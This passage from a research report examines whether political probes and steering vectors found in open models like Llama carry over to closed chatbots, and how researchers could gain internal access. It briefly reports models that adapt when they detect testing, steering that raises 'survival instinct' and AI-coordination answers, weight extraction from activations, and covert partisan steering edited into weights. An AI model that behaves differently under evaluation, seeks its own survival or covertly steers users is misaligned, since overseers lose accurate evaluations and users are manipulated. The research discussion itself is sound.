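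## Whether findings from open models hold for closed ones

Political research on the insides of language models uses open-weight models, but most people who ask a chatbot about politics use a closed one. Tam opens *The Amplifying Mirror* with ChatGPT and draws conclusions about language models in general, although its experiments cover only Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The reasoning behind this kind of step is usually something like:

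1. Open and closed chatbots are transformers that learned from much of the same text.
2. Models that are alike in these ways form similar internal representations.
3. Llama has a direction that separates Democratic from Republican text.
4. So ChatGPT and Claude probably have one too.

The conclusion that a finding holds for closed models can mean at least three things. The weakest version is that a closed model has some direction in its activations that separates the parties. A stronger version adds that the direction appears at a similar depth and that shifting activations along it has similar effects. The strongest is that the direction shapes the answers people get from the product.

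Premise 1 is probably true, though developers of closed models publish little about their architecture or data. The term "transformer" also covers a wider range of designs than it used to. For example, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses only 16 of its 896 "expert" networks for a given request, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. It also has a new attention design. Most of the disagreement is about premise 2.

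### The same concept in different coordinates

There is no reason to expect Tam's vector to mean anything if it is copied into Claude, because different models can represent the same concept along unrelated directions. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) fitted probes for empathy in three open models, Phi-3, Qwen2.5 and Dolphin. Each probe was nearly perfect within its own model (AUC of at least 0.996), but the probes' agreement between models was close to zero (correlations of −0.06 to 0.18).

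To compare models, researchers therefore need either a measure that ignores coordinates or a map from one model's coordinates to the other's.

### How similar the representations are

The best-known version of premise 2 is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), which holds that models' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the models grow. Researchers often test it with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between pairs of texts in one model with those in another and gives 1 for a perfect match. Another measure, neighbour overlap, counts how many of each text's k nearest texts are the same in both models.

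Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that wide models get high CKA scores by chance. For example, if two models' activations were unrelated noise spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, their CKA on 800 texts would be about 4,096/(4,096 + 800), or 0.84. Real activations are less evenly spread, so the problem is usually smaller, but it grows with the model's width. For k neighbours among n texts, the chance level of neighbour overlap is only k/(n − 1), which is 1.3% for ten neighbours among 800 texts. Many studies also report the best match among all pairs of layers, which makes high chance scores more likely for deeper models because they have more pairs.

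Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the texts in one model, recalculating the score many times, and counting only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. After the correction, the convergence that CKA had shown largely disappeared, while neighbour overlap remained. They compared models of different kinds of data, such as images and text, so two language models might well have more in common. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that neighbour overlap is a much weaker form of agreement than the hypothesis claims.

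Even this weaker agreement would be useful for studying party affiliation. If a tweet attacking the tax authority had the same neighbours in Llama and Claude, and most of them were Republican, a probe could probably separate the parties in both models. But shared neighbours would not tell us what happens when someone steers either model along the direction the probe found.

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) ran 800 reasoning problems through open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They compared the models' internal representations using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity. CKA averaged 0.875 in the layers before what they call the decision point and 0.274 in the layers after it. Steering acts through the later layers, so if those differ between models, similar interventions could easily have different effects.

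The 0.875 is less impressive than it looks, because in a separate comparison, models with random weights scored 0.864 and trained models scored 0.612. The "decision point" is the first layer where a probe can predict better than chance whether the model's answer will be correct, but the model may not have decided anything by then.

Usama and Chang also applied probes for correctness from one model to another. The probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information that the probes used changed at most 5.5% of answers. Probes for correctness may be unusually hard to transfer because each model fails on different problems, whereas a tweet's party is the same for every model.

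### Moving directions between models

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report much better transfer in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*. They ran the same texts through two models, fitted a matrix T that converts the first model's activations into the second's, and then used T to convert steering vectors. The table shows the results of steering Llama-2 with its own vectors and with vectors from other models.

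| Result in Llama-2 | No steering | Own vector | From Qwen2 | From Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of answers favouring coordination with other AIs | 30.1% | 75.2% | 73.1% | 75.0% |
| Probability of answers showing a survival instinct | 33.9% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Harmful replies | 0% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Happiness of replies (0–10) | 5.6 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 8.9 |

The top two rows may be too good to be evidence. Let S and R be tables of the first and second model's activations, with one row per text. Their steering vectors for these concepts are averages of differences between rows, which we can write as wS and wR for the same list of weights w. If there are fewer texts than numbers in each activation (4,096 in Llama), the fit is normally perfect, so ST = R. Then

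(wS)T = w(ST) = wR

If researchers fit T on the same texts that define the concept, as Huang and colleagues did in their main experiment, the converted vector is exactly the second model's own vector, whatever the first model represents. It would work even if the first model's activations were random noise.

They also fitted T on texts about one concept, used it to convert vectors for another, and report that this worked too. That result does not follow from the algebra, so it is better evidence that the models organise concepts in similar ways. None of the eleven concepts was political, although one was fairness towards women.

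Models from the same family should be the easiest case, because they usually share training data. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) fitted maps between small and large versions of Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2. A probe from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model did about as well on converted activations from the 160-million-parameter model as a probe trained on the larger model. Steering vectors for the language of a reply worked well for some languages and poorly for others when moved between Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) also moved steering vectors between models of different sizes, within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families.

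Transfer between developers is less reliable. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) trained small networks to convert activations between Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. For 45–50% of test questions, the converted activation was closest to the target model's own activation for that question, compared with 5% by chance. But inserting the converted activation while the target model generated text affected the output in only one of the three model pairs. In that pair, 23.3% of the texts matched the right question, compared with none when the inserted activation was for a wrong question.

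The experiment is small. The 23.3% is 7 of 30 texts, and since each question had three runs, those seven could come from as few as three questions. Both failures had Mistral as the target, so the method might not suit Mistral. Still, a converted activation can be recognisable to a researcher yet have no detectable effect on the model's writing.

All these methods need activations from both models. Outsiders therefore cannot fit a map from Llama to Claude, even if a good one exists.

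### Political features that only one model has

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) provides the most relevant political evidence. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary for two models, so a shared feature has a direction in each. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for features that only one model could use, then trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

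One of Qwen's exclusive features was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made Qwen write propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Llama had an exclusive feature for American exceptionalism. Across 30 prompts, steering each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. However, a sycophancy vector from Llama, once converted through the shared features, made Qwen flatter users in much the same way.

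Reserving space for exclusive features makes the crosscoder more likely to find some, and Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of those it found did not reflect meaningful differences in behaviour. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five training runs and the American one in four. The researchers also stress that Llama may represent alignment with the Communist Party well without having a single direction that matches Qwen's.

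A direction for Democrats and Republicans is probably more widely shared across models than either of these features. Partisan writing is common in English training text, and recognising it helps any model predict the next word. How a model responds to a partisan subject depends more on the developer's later training, so exclusive features seem most likely there. For instance, Jiralerspong and Bricken found an exclusive feature in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that controls refusals over copyright.

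### What changes with size

Most political experiments on activations use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 350 times as many parameters as an 8-billion-parameter model. Few studies compare how models of different sizes represent political concepts internally, but several compare their answers.

In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German quiz that matches voters with parties. They converted each model's agreement with five parties into imaginary seats in the Bundestag and averaged the positions of the seats. The models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 9% left of centre, those with 32 billion averaged 14%, and the larger ones averaged 22%.

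The scale follows the seating plan, with Die Linke at one end, the AfD at the other and the Greens exactly in the middle, so a model that gave every seat to the Greens would, oddly, count as perfectly centrist. Only Llama 2 and Llama 3 appear in two sizes, so only two comparisons between sizes keep the developer the same. Extending the trend to 2.8 trillion parameters would put a model more than 40% to the left, which is not a credible estimate.

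Other studies find a similar pattern with exceptions. Gurgurov and colleagues compared sizes within the Llama, Qwen and Aya families in 14 languages. The larger models were generally more left-wing and libertarian, but not consistently in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish or Persian. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, larger Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models followed political personas more clearly. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) assigned moral values to Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each value mostly moved the answers in the same direction at every size, though the larger models tended to give more extreme ones. Bernardelle and colleagues found that larger models often shifted more under a right-authoritarian label.

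The direction of a political effect seems to carry over between model sizes better than its strength does. But this evidence is only about the models' answers, and an 8B and a 70B model could produce similar ones through different internal processes.

### The models people study and the models people use

The best open models are now only a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the gap as the time since a closed model first reached an open model's score. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. In its May analysis, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average gap since January at four months.

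The gap between open and closed models varies by skill. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). None of these measures tests political knowledge or opinions.

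This gap matters much less than the one between the models in political studies and current products. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 a year later. Many researchers have little choice of model, because the best open ones are too large for them to run. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 accelerator chips, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below it.

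### How far the evidence reaches

ChatGPT and Claude very likely each have some direction that separates Democratic from Republican text. Probes for lawmakers' positions have worked in small models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and Google, and a larger model trained on similar text should encode at least as much about the parties. Vicuna, one of Kim and colleagues' three 7B models, adds little evidence because it is a fine-tuned Llama. Whether ChatGPT and Claude also have a finer scale of ideology is less certain, since this has not been proven even in Llama.

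The evidence that steering would work similarly in closed models is weak. The useful layers tend to be in the middle of small models, and they might be at a similar relative depth in large ones. But the effects of steering vary even among small models. In Zhang's labelling task, Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 mostly moved in opposite directions, so we can't predict from these results which way Claude would move.

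Open models provide almost no evidence that a partisan direction shapes a closed product's answers. Even in Llama, it isn't clear how much the direction affects ordinary answers. Each developer also has its own alignment training, and its products add system prompts, search and filters. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' audit, loaded vocabulary made open models switch sides four times as often as closed ones, so results from the open models would have poorly predicted how the closed ones behaved. Developers can study their own closed models directly, and the next section discusses what they have published.

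### A test with predictions fixed in advance

Researchers could test the inference without any developer publishing its weights:

1. **Measure open models.** Take at least eight, from different developers and of different sizes. In each, fit a probe for party and record its AUC on politicians it has not seen, the depth at which the AUC levels off, and how far steering changes blind ratings of essays. Set the push to the distance that an instruction to write as a conservative moves the activations.
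2. **Publish predictions.** Give a range for each result in a closed model, and the code that will measure it.
3. **Run the code on the closed model.** The developer does this on its own servers and reports the results, whatever they are. It also steers along random directions, and repeats the procedure for a non-political concept, such as the language of a reply, to check that the code works.
4. **Test the product.** With the system prompt, search and filters switched on, the developer holds the model's position on the partisan direction at its average while the model answers ordinary political questions. Raters compare these answers with the normal ones, without knowing which are which.

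The predictions have to be about accuracy, depth and effects because the vector itself depends on the model's coordinates, unlike the accuracy of the best linear probe.

Suppose the AUC levels off at an average of 45% of the way through eight open models, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the closed model is one more model of the same kind, its result should fall within

45 ± 2.36 × 5 × √(1 + 1/8)

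with 95% probability, or between about 32% and 58%. A result outside this range would be evidence that the closed model is different. If the range for the steering effect includes zero, the open models don't even predict its sign, and the researchers should say so before the developer runs anything.

Cárdenas Piepereit set a small precedent by writing down success criteria before each test and reporting the failures alongside the one success. A developer might prefer not to publish an embarrassing result, so it should commit to publication before testing starts. Testing one closed model would not be enough, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could differ from each other as much as either differs from Meta's.

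Researchers could rehearse the first three steps now by making predictions from small models and testing them on a large open one. Meta's Muse Spark would be an interesting choice. *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open* (City News Service, 2026) reports that it was closed when it launched in April. Meta has since released weights under that name. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is probably the closest outsiders can get to ChatGPT. If predictions from 8B models fail on both, researchers have little reason to trust them for GPT-6.2 Astra.

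## Ways of giving researchers internal access, and their costs

If a developer ran outside researchers' code on a closed model, as the test above requires, the researchers would learn about its activations without holding its weights. Other arrangements give researchers more access or less.

| Arrangement | Who can look | What they can do | Can others repeat the work? | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
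| Downloaded weights | Anyone with the hardware | Anything, including further training | Yes, as long as someone keeps a copy | The developer cannot recall the model or see how people use it |
| Remote service for open models | Anyone with an account | Read and change activations, compute gradients | Yes, through the service or on their own hardware | The service may drop a model or close |
| Study by the developer | The developer's staff | Anything | Usually not | The developer chooses the questions and what to publish |
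| Outside evaluation of a closed model | A few approved people | Whatever the contract allows | Only another approved team | Secrets may leak, or the developer may limit the findings |

### Downloading the weights

Researchers can download and run small models without much hardware. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights of 2 bytes each, so it takes up about 16 GB and runs on one good graphics card.

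Its activations can need far more space. Tam's study of congressional tweets used the residual stream, which has 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers. At 2 bytes per number, saving the last token of every tweet takes

190,491 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 50 GB

Saving every token took 6.6 TB, about 132 times as much as saving one token per tweet. Few tweets have 132 tokens, so the files probably used 4 bytes per number or included padding (filler that brings short texts up to a common length). A researcher who wants only the last token at layer 18 needs 1.6 GB.

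Running the tweets through the model is quick. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or 16 billion per token for Llama 3.1 8B. At 2 bytes per number, 6.6 TB holds the activations for about 25 million tokens, which take 4 × 10¹⁷ operations to process. A data-centre chip performing 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in a little over an hour, not counting the time to write the files or train a sparse autoencoder on them. It may therefore be cheaper to rerun the tweets for each new question than to store 6.6 TB.

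Larger models need much more storage and memory. Llama 3.1 405B produces 16,384 numbers per token at each of its 126 layers, so each saved token takes almost 16 times as much space, and Tam's full set would fill about 100 TB. The weights alone occupy 810 GB, slightly more than ten chips with 80 GB of memory each can hold.

This probably helps to explain why researchers study weak models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 61% studied models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Much stronger open models were already available.

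### Running an experiment on a shared model

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' answer is to let many researchers share one running copy of a large model. NNsight is the software that a researcher installs, and NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, is the service that hosts the models, with funding from the US National Science Foundation. These lines do remotely much the same as the hook near the start of this report did on the researcher's own machine:

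```python
from nnsight import LanguageModel

lm = LanguageModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B")
heads = lm.model.layers[14].self_attn.o_proj

with lm.trace("Medicare for All would", remote=True):
    saved = heads.input.clone().save()  # send these activations back
    heads.input[:, -1, :] += shift      # change them at the last token
    out = lm.output.save()              # send back the result
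```

The experiment then goes through four steps:

1. **Record.** NNsight does not run the lines inside the `with` block straight away. It turns them into an intervention graph, a list of operations that also records where the experiment reads a value from the model and where it writes one back.
2. **Send.** NNsight saves the graph as a text file and sends it to NDIF.
3. **Run.** NDIF already has the model in memory. It runs the prompt and carries out the researcher's operations when the computation reaches the right layer.
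4. **Return.** NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher marked with `save`.

The graph must not contain a loop. For example, an experiment cannot use an activation from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same run, because layer 20's value depends on layer 10's.

Several people can use the same copy of the model at once, because each person's changes apply only to their own run. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, also lets staff inspect large models remotely, but it runs whatever code they write. That makes sharing a copy unsafe, so each user needs a separate one.

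In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B took about six seconds to load on a researcher's own allocation of chips. Copying activations between runs for a batch of 32 prompts took another third of a second. NDIF, which runs models remotely, removes the loading time but adds a roughly constant communication delay. In their set-up, NDIF was faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

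Leaving the activations on the server saves more. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran one of their tests over a network that carried about 60 MB a second. At that speed, downloading 6.6 TB of activations would take 31 hours. A researcher could instead send a probe for each layer to the server and download only one score per tweet and layer. At 4 bytes each, the scores would total 24 MB and arrive in under a second.

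Work done this way is also easy to repeat. A researcher can publish the intervention graph, and others can run it on NDIF or on their own copy of the same weights. If NDIF closed or stopped hosting a model, other researchers could still check the result on their own copy, though less conveniently.

### How activations can give away the weights

NDIF does not host closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that companies could offer the same kind of service while keeping their weights secret. That is probably true, but a company would have to limit what the service sends back much more strictly than NDIF does, because activations can reveal the weights.

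A researcher who can see enough of a matrix's inputs and outputs can copy the matrix. For example, if a matrix turns the input (1, 0) into (3, 5) and the input (0, 1) into (2, 4), its first column must be (3, 5) and its second (2, 4). Each Q matrix in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 columns, so a researcher could solve for every entry in one layer's Q matrices from their inputs and outputs for 4,096 sufficiently different tokens. Fourteen essays of 300 tokens would be about enough, although rounding would make the copy slightly inexact.

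Log-probabilities reveal less, but Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and details of its architecture. They also worry that an evaluator who works for several developers could accidentally carry ideas from one to another.

One protection is to limit how much data leaves the server. The 24 MB of probe scores is 0.15% of the size of Llama's 16 GB of weights, so it could not contain a full copy of the model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes combining such a limit with special hardware that protects the computation and a standard interface that gives evaluators analytical results without the raw parameters. Charnock and colleagues think that privacy tools of this sort must become more efficient before developers can rely on them for large models.

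Developers could also have evaluators work on site, keep a log of what they do and sign non-disclosure agreements. These measures seem adequate for a political study, because its useful results are mostly a few accuracies, correlations and ratings, and even the partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B takes up only 8 KB.

### Studies by the developer

A developer avoids these problems when its own staff do the research. In October 2024, Anthropic published *Evaluating Feature Steering*, in which its researchers strengthened and weakened 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet and tested the model for social bias and political opinions. Moderate steering changed the model's answers without much harm to its general abilities, but features often affected subjects their labels did not mention.

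This study is direct evidence that steering can change political answers in at least one closed model, which experiments on Llama could only suggest. It provides little evidence about which way steering would shift a newer Claude's answers, or by how much. Outsiders could not repeat the experiment when the study was published, and Anthropic has since retired Claude 3 Sonnet, so they can no longer even compare its answers.

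In May 2026, Anthropic described natural language autoencoders, which put the content of an activation into ordinary words. It used them on Claude and also released versions for open models, so other researchers can test how reliable the method is, though they cannot check Anthropic's findings about Claude. These descriptions would be especially useful for political features, whose labels currently depend on someone reading a few dozen tweets. Researchers would still need to test whether the descriptions predict the effects of steering.

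Developers can also run studies that outsiders design. Anthropic (2026) tried this in the spring with data on how people use Claude, without giving access to activations. Groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied roughly 250,000 conversations. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. Anthropic could review the findings for accuracy, user privacy, confidential information and anything that would help people misuse Claude. Otherwise, the researchers could publish what they liked, including results inconvenient for the company.

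A contract like that would suit a study of political directions in Claude. In the pilot, the researchers could not read the conversations, so they tested their questions on a public set of chats, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Similarly, code that finds a partisan direction in Llama might fail in Claude for a purely technical reason, and a researcher who cannot look at the activations would struggle to tell this failure from a real difference between the models. Running the code first on a non-political concept, such as the language of a reply, would catch some of these failures.

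### Access levels for outside evaluators

Most arguments for giving outsiders access to closed models come from people who test for dangerous behaviour. Casper and colleagues argue that evaluators should use white-box techniques as well as questioning the model, partly because they should be able to explain why it behaves as it does. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, adds that models increasingly notice when someone is testing them and adapt their behaviour.

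That argument also applies to political questionnaires. Models already seem to adjust their answers depending on who they infer is asking. If a model recognises the Political Compass and answers more moderately than it would to an ordinary user, its replies will mislead an auditor. A probe might show that the model has recognised a test, but researchers would have to check that the probe wasn't responding only to the questionnaire's style.

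Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for tests of dangerous capabilities. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to work. The last column of this table applies the levels to political research.

| Level | Main access to the model | What a political researcher could add |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Replies, raw reasoning, checkpoints, versions without safety training, filters that can be switched off | Separate the model's refusals from the filters', and find when in training a lean appears |
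| AL2 | The above, plus log-probabilities, control of sampling and fine-tuning on custom data | Compare the probabilities of "illegal" and "undocumented" before "immigrants" |
| AL3 | The above, plus all activations and gradients, and fine-tuning with a custom objective | Fit probes, steer along a direction and ablate it |

AL1 is much better than an ordinary API account because it includes the system prompt. An auditor could use it to test whether hidden instructions explain why loaded vocabulary sways closed models less than open ones. Probing requires AL3, because AL2 does not include activations.

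The levels also help to interpret the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which asks developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code mentions three standards that could count as appropriate (best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods) but does not specify what access each involves. Charnock and colleagues match them to AL1, AL2 and AL3, though they accept that others may read the Code differently. On their reading, a signatory must provide at least AL1, and showing evaluators activations goes beyond current practice.

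The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, whereas outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Code addresses large-scale risks such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An ordinary left or right lean in a model would not obviously qualify, so a political scientist could not count on the Code to obtain even AL1.

Researchers with deep access also need to be sure they are studying the same model that the public uses. A developer might, by mistake or otherwise, give evaluators a version that differs from the product, and researchers could learn little about the answers users receive from even a perfect probe on that version. *Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits on four levels, according to how much auditors rely on the company's word for such things. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top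 two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026.

### What evaluators have received since January 2026

Charnock and colleagues wrote in January that outside evaluators had not piloted white-box access to closed models. Most of the access developers have given since then is still not white-box.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) again received raw reasoning, along with a "railfree" version of the model, all through an API. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before publication. Ordinary customers do not get raw reasoning, but Charnock and colleagues still classify access to it as black-box.

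OpenAI went further on November 16, when it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the project, the assessors can use model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the separate projects:

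- **Apollo Research** will assess whether models try to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results.
- **Transluce** will review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI to analyse models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training.

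Goodfire's project seems to be the first publicly announced case of outsiders working on the internals of OpenAI's closed models, so Charnock and colleagues' statement is probably going out of date. But Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Goodfire do not define "deep access". Goodfire plans to publish some findings, which may show whether its staff can change activations as well as read them.

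In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the agreements fall well short of that. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, and Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved. OpenAI says that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

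The rules on publication matter most to a scientific reader. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months and may explain publicly what limited their work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Disclosing the limits should prevent a limited study from looking complete, but it would help less with a study that others wanted to build on. If OpenAI removed the layer, the steering strength and the training data from a report on a partisan direction, readers might trust the conclusion but could not use it to predict anything about another model.

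None of the four projects concerns political ideology or censorship. A political scientist who wanted to join a future round would need to persuade OpenAI that their subject belongs in a safety assessment, and that case might be easiest to make for research on covert persuasion.

### What the US government asks vendors to disclose

The main US rule on political bias in AI, the July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, calls for documents rather than internal access. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

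Vendors can meet the order's requirement to be open about such judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documentation. The order also tells the government's budget office to avoid requiring vendors to disclose weights "where practicable", which is a strong preference but slightly less than a full exemption. In its December 2025 guidance, the office asks agencies to obtain material such as acceptable-use policies and model cards, which summarize how a developer built and tested a model.

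The system prompt is useful because it can reveal an explicit instruction to favour one side. The other documents mostly describe behaviour or the developer's intentions, so they could not show whether a model has learned a slant in training that its developer never wrote down. The order, however, is aimed at intentional bias. With internal access, researchers might use a probe and an ablation to show that a partisan direction affects the answers, but they could not show whether anyone intended it to. Training records and interviews with staff would be better evidence of intention.

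### The dispute over releasing weights

Only published weights let people study a model without the developer's permission. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists independent scrutiny and replication among the benefits of release, and weighs them against risks that developers cannot undo. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models and so has a commercial interest in open weights.

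The political research in this report is good evidence for releasing weights. Tam's claim that alignment training disconnects partisan structure from a model's writing may be wrong, and anyone with the two Llama models can test it. If a developer had made the same claim about a closed model, readers could only have asked for more details. Open weights also let researchers work without the developer's permission. Chinese developers would probably not have invited foreign researchers to look for the mechanism behind their models' silence on Tiananmen Square.

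The main argument against releasing weights is that release is irreversible. A developer that finds a partisan slant in its closed model can correct it for every user. If the model is open, the developer can publish a corrected version, but the old copies remain and nobody has to replace them. Those lasting copies also let researchers repeat a study years later, so the benefit and the drawback are hard to separate.

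People who adapt an open model may also accidentally change its political leanings. Tse and colleagues warn that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, and that a flaw in a popular base model spreads to many products. Zhang and colleagues found spillover between topics, so a company that trained an open model to answer questions about energy policy might also change what the model writes about immigration, and never check for it.

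### Covert partisan steering

The experiments in this report change activations while the model runs, but someone with the weights could deliberately make such a change permanent. To ablate a direction d, they would subtract the part that lies along d from each column of every matrix that writes to the residual stream, just as for an activation. The model could then no longer write anything along d. Adding a fixed vector at one layer similarly makes steering permanent. The altered model needs no unusual instructions, and its users would have no obvious sign that anyone had changed it.

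Anyone who has both the original and the altered weights can find the change by subtracting one set from the other. But a chatbot's operator doesn't have to publish the altered weights, and users would see only the replies. An auditor who suspected which open model the chatbot was built on could run the original privately and compare the two models' answers. This would give good evidence of a slant but could miss one that appears only on rare subjects.

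It is less clear how much this danger depends on open weights. A customer of a closed model can write a hidden system prompt that tells it to favour a party, and prompting often works as well as steering. But the closed model's provider can watch for abuse and suspend the account. Tse and colleagues stress that developers can no longer do this monitoring once they publish the weights, and that users can also remove any watermark or label that marks text as machine-made. So open weights probably add little to a propagandist's ability to produce partisan text, but they make it easier to do so unnoticed.

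Closed weights do not prevent covert steering by the developer. A company could add a partisan vector to its own chatbot, and outsiders could look for evidence of it only in the replies. This gives people who worry about a few powerful companies a reason to prefer open models, though anyone more worried about anonymous propagandists has some reason to prefer closed ones. Tse and colleagues count a wider distribution of power among the benefits of releasing weights.

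They do not think the benefits settle whether a developer should release a particular model. Because most safeguards disappear with release, they want developers to set stricter limits for open models than for models behind an API, covering large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, among other dangers. A developer would consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do and how well society could cope.

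The framework applies only to open models near the frontier. The 7B and 8B models used in most political research are far below the frontier, and their weights are already public, so the dispute hardly affects current studies. It matters for testing whether the findings hold in ChatGPT or Claude. Even for those models, a developer could run researchers' code instead of publishing the weights, provided it kept the tested version available and let a second team repeat the work.

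Developers could also publish the weights of closed models that they have retired. Tse and colleagues note that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Waiting therefore keeps both options available. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was retired after fourteen months, much longer than open models now take to catch up, so a retired model's weights would probably give a propagandist little that newer open models do not already offer. Researchers could use the weights to test predictions based on Llama on a commercial model. Developers might still refuse, because old weights can contain trade secrets used in their current products.
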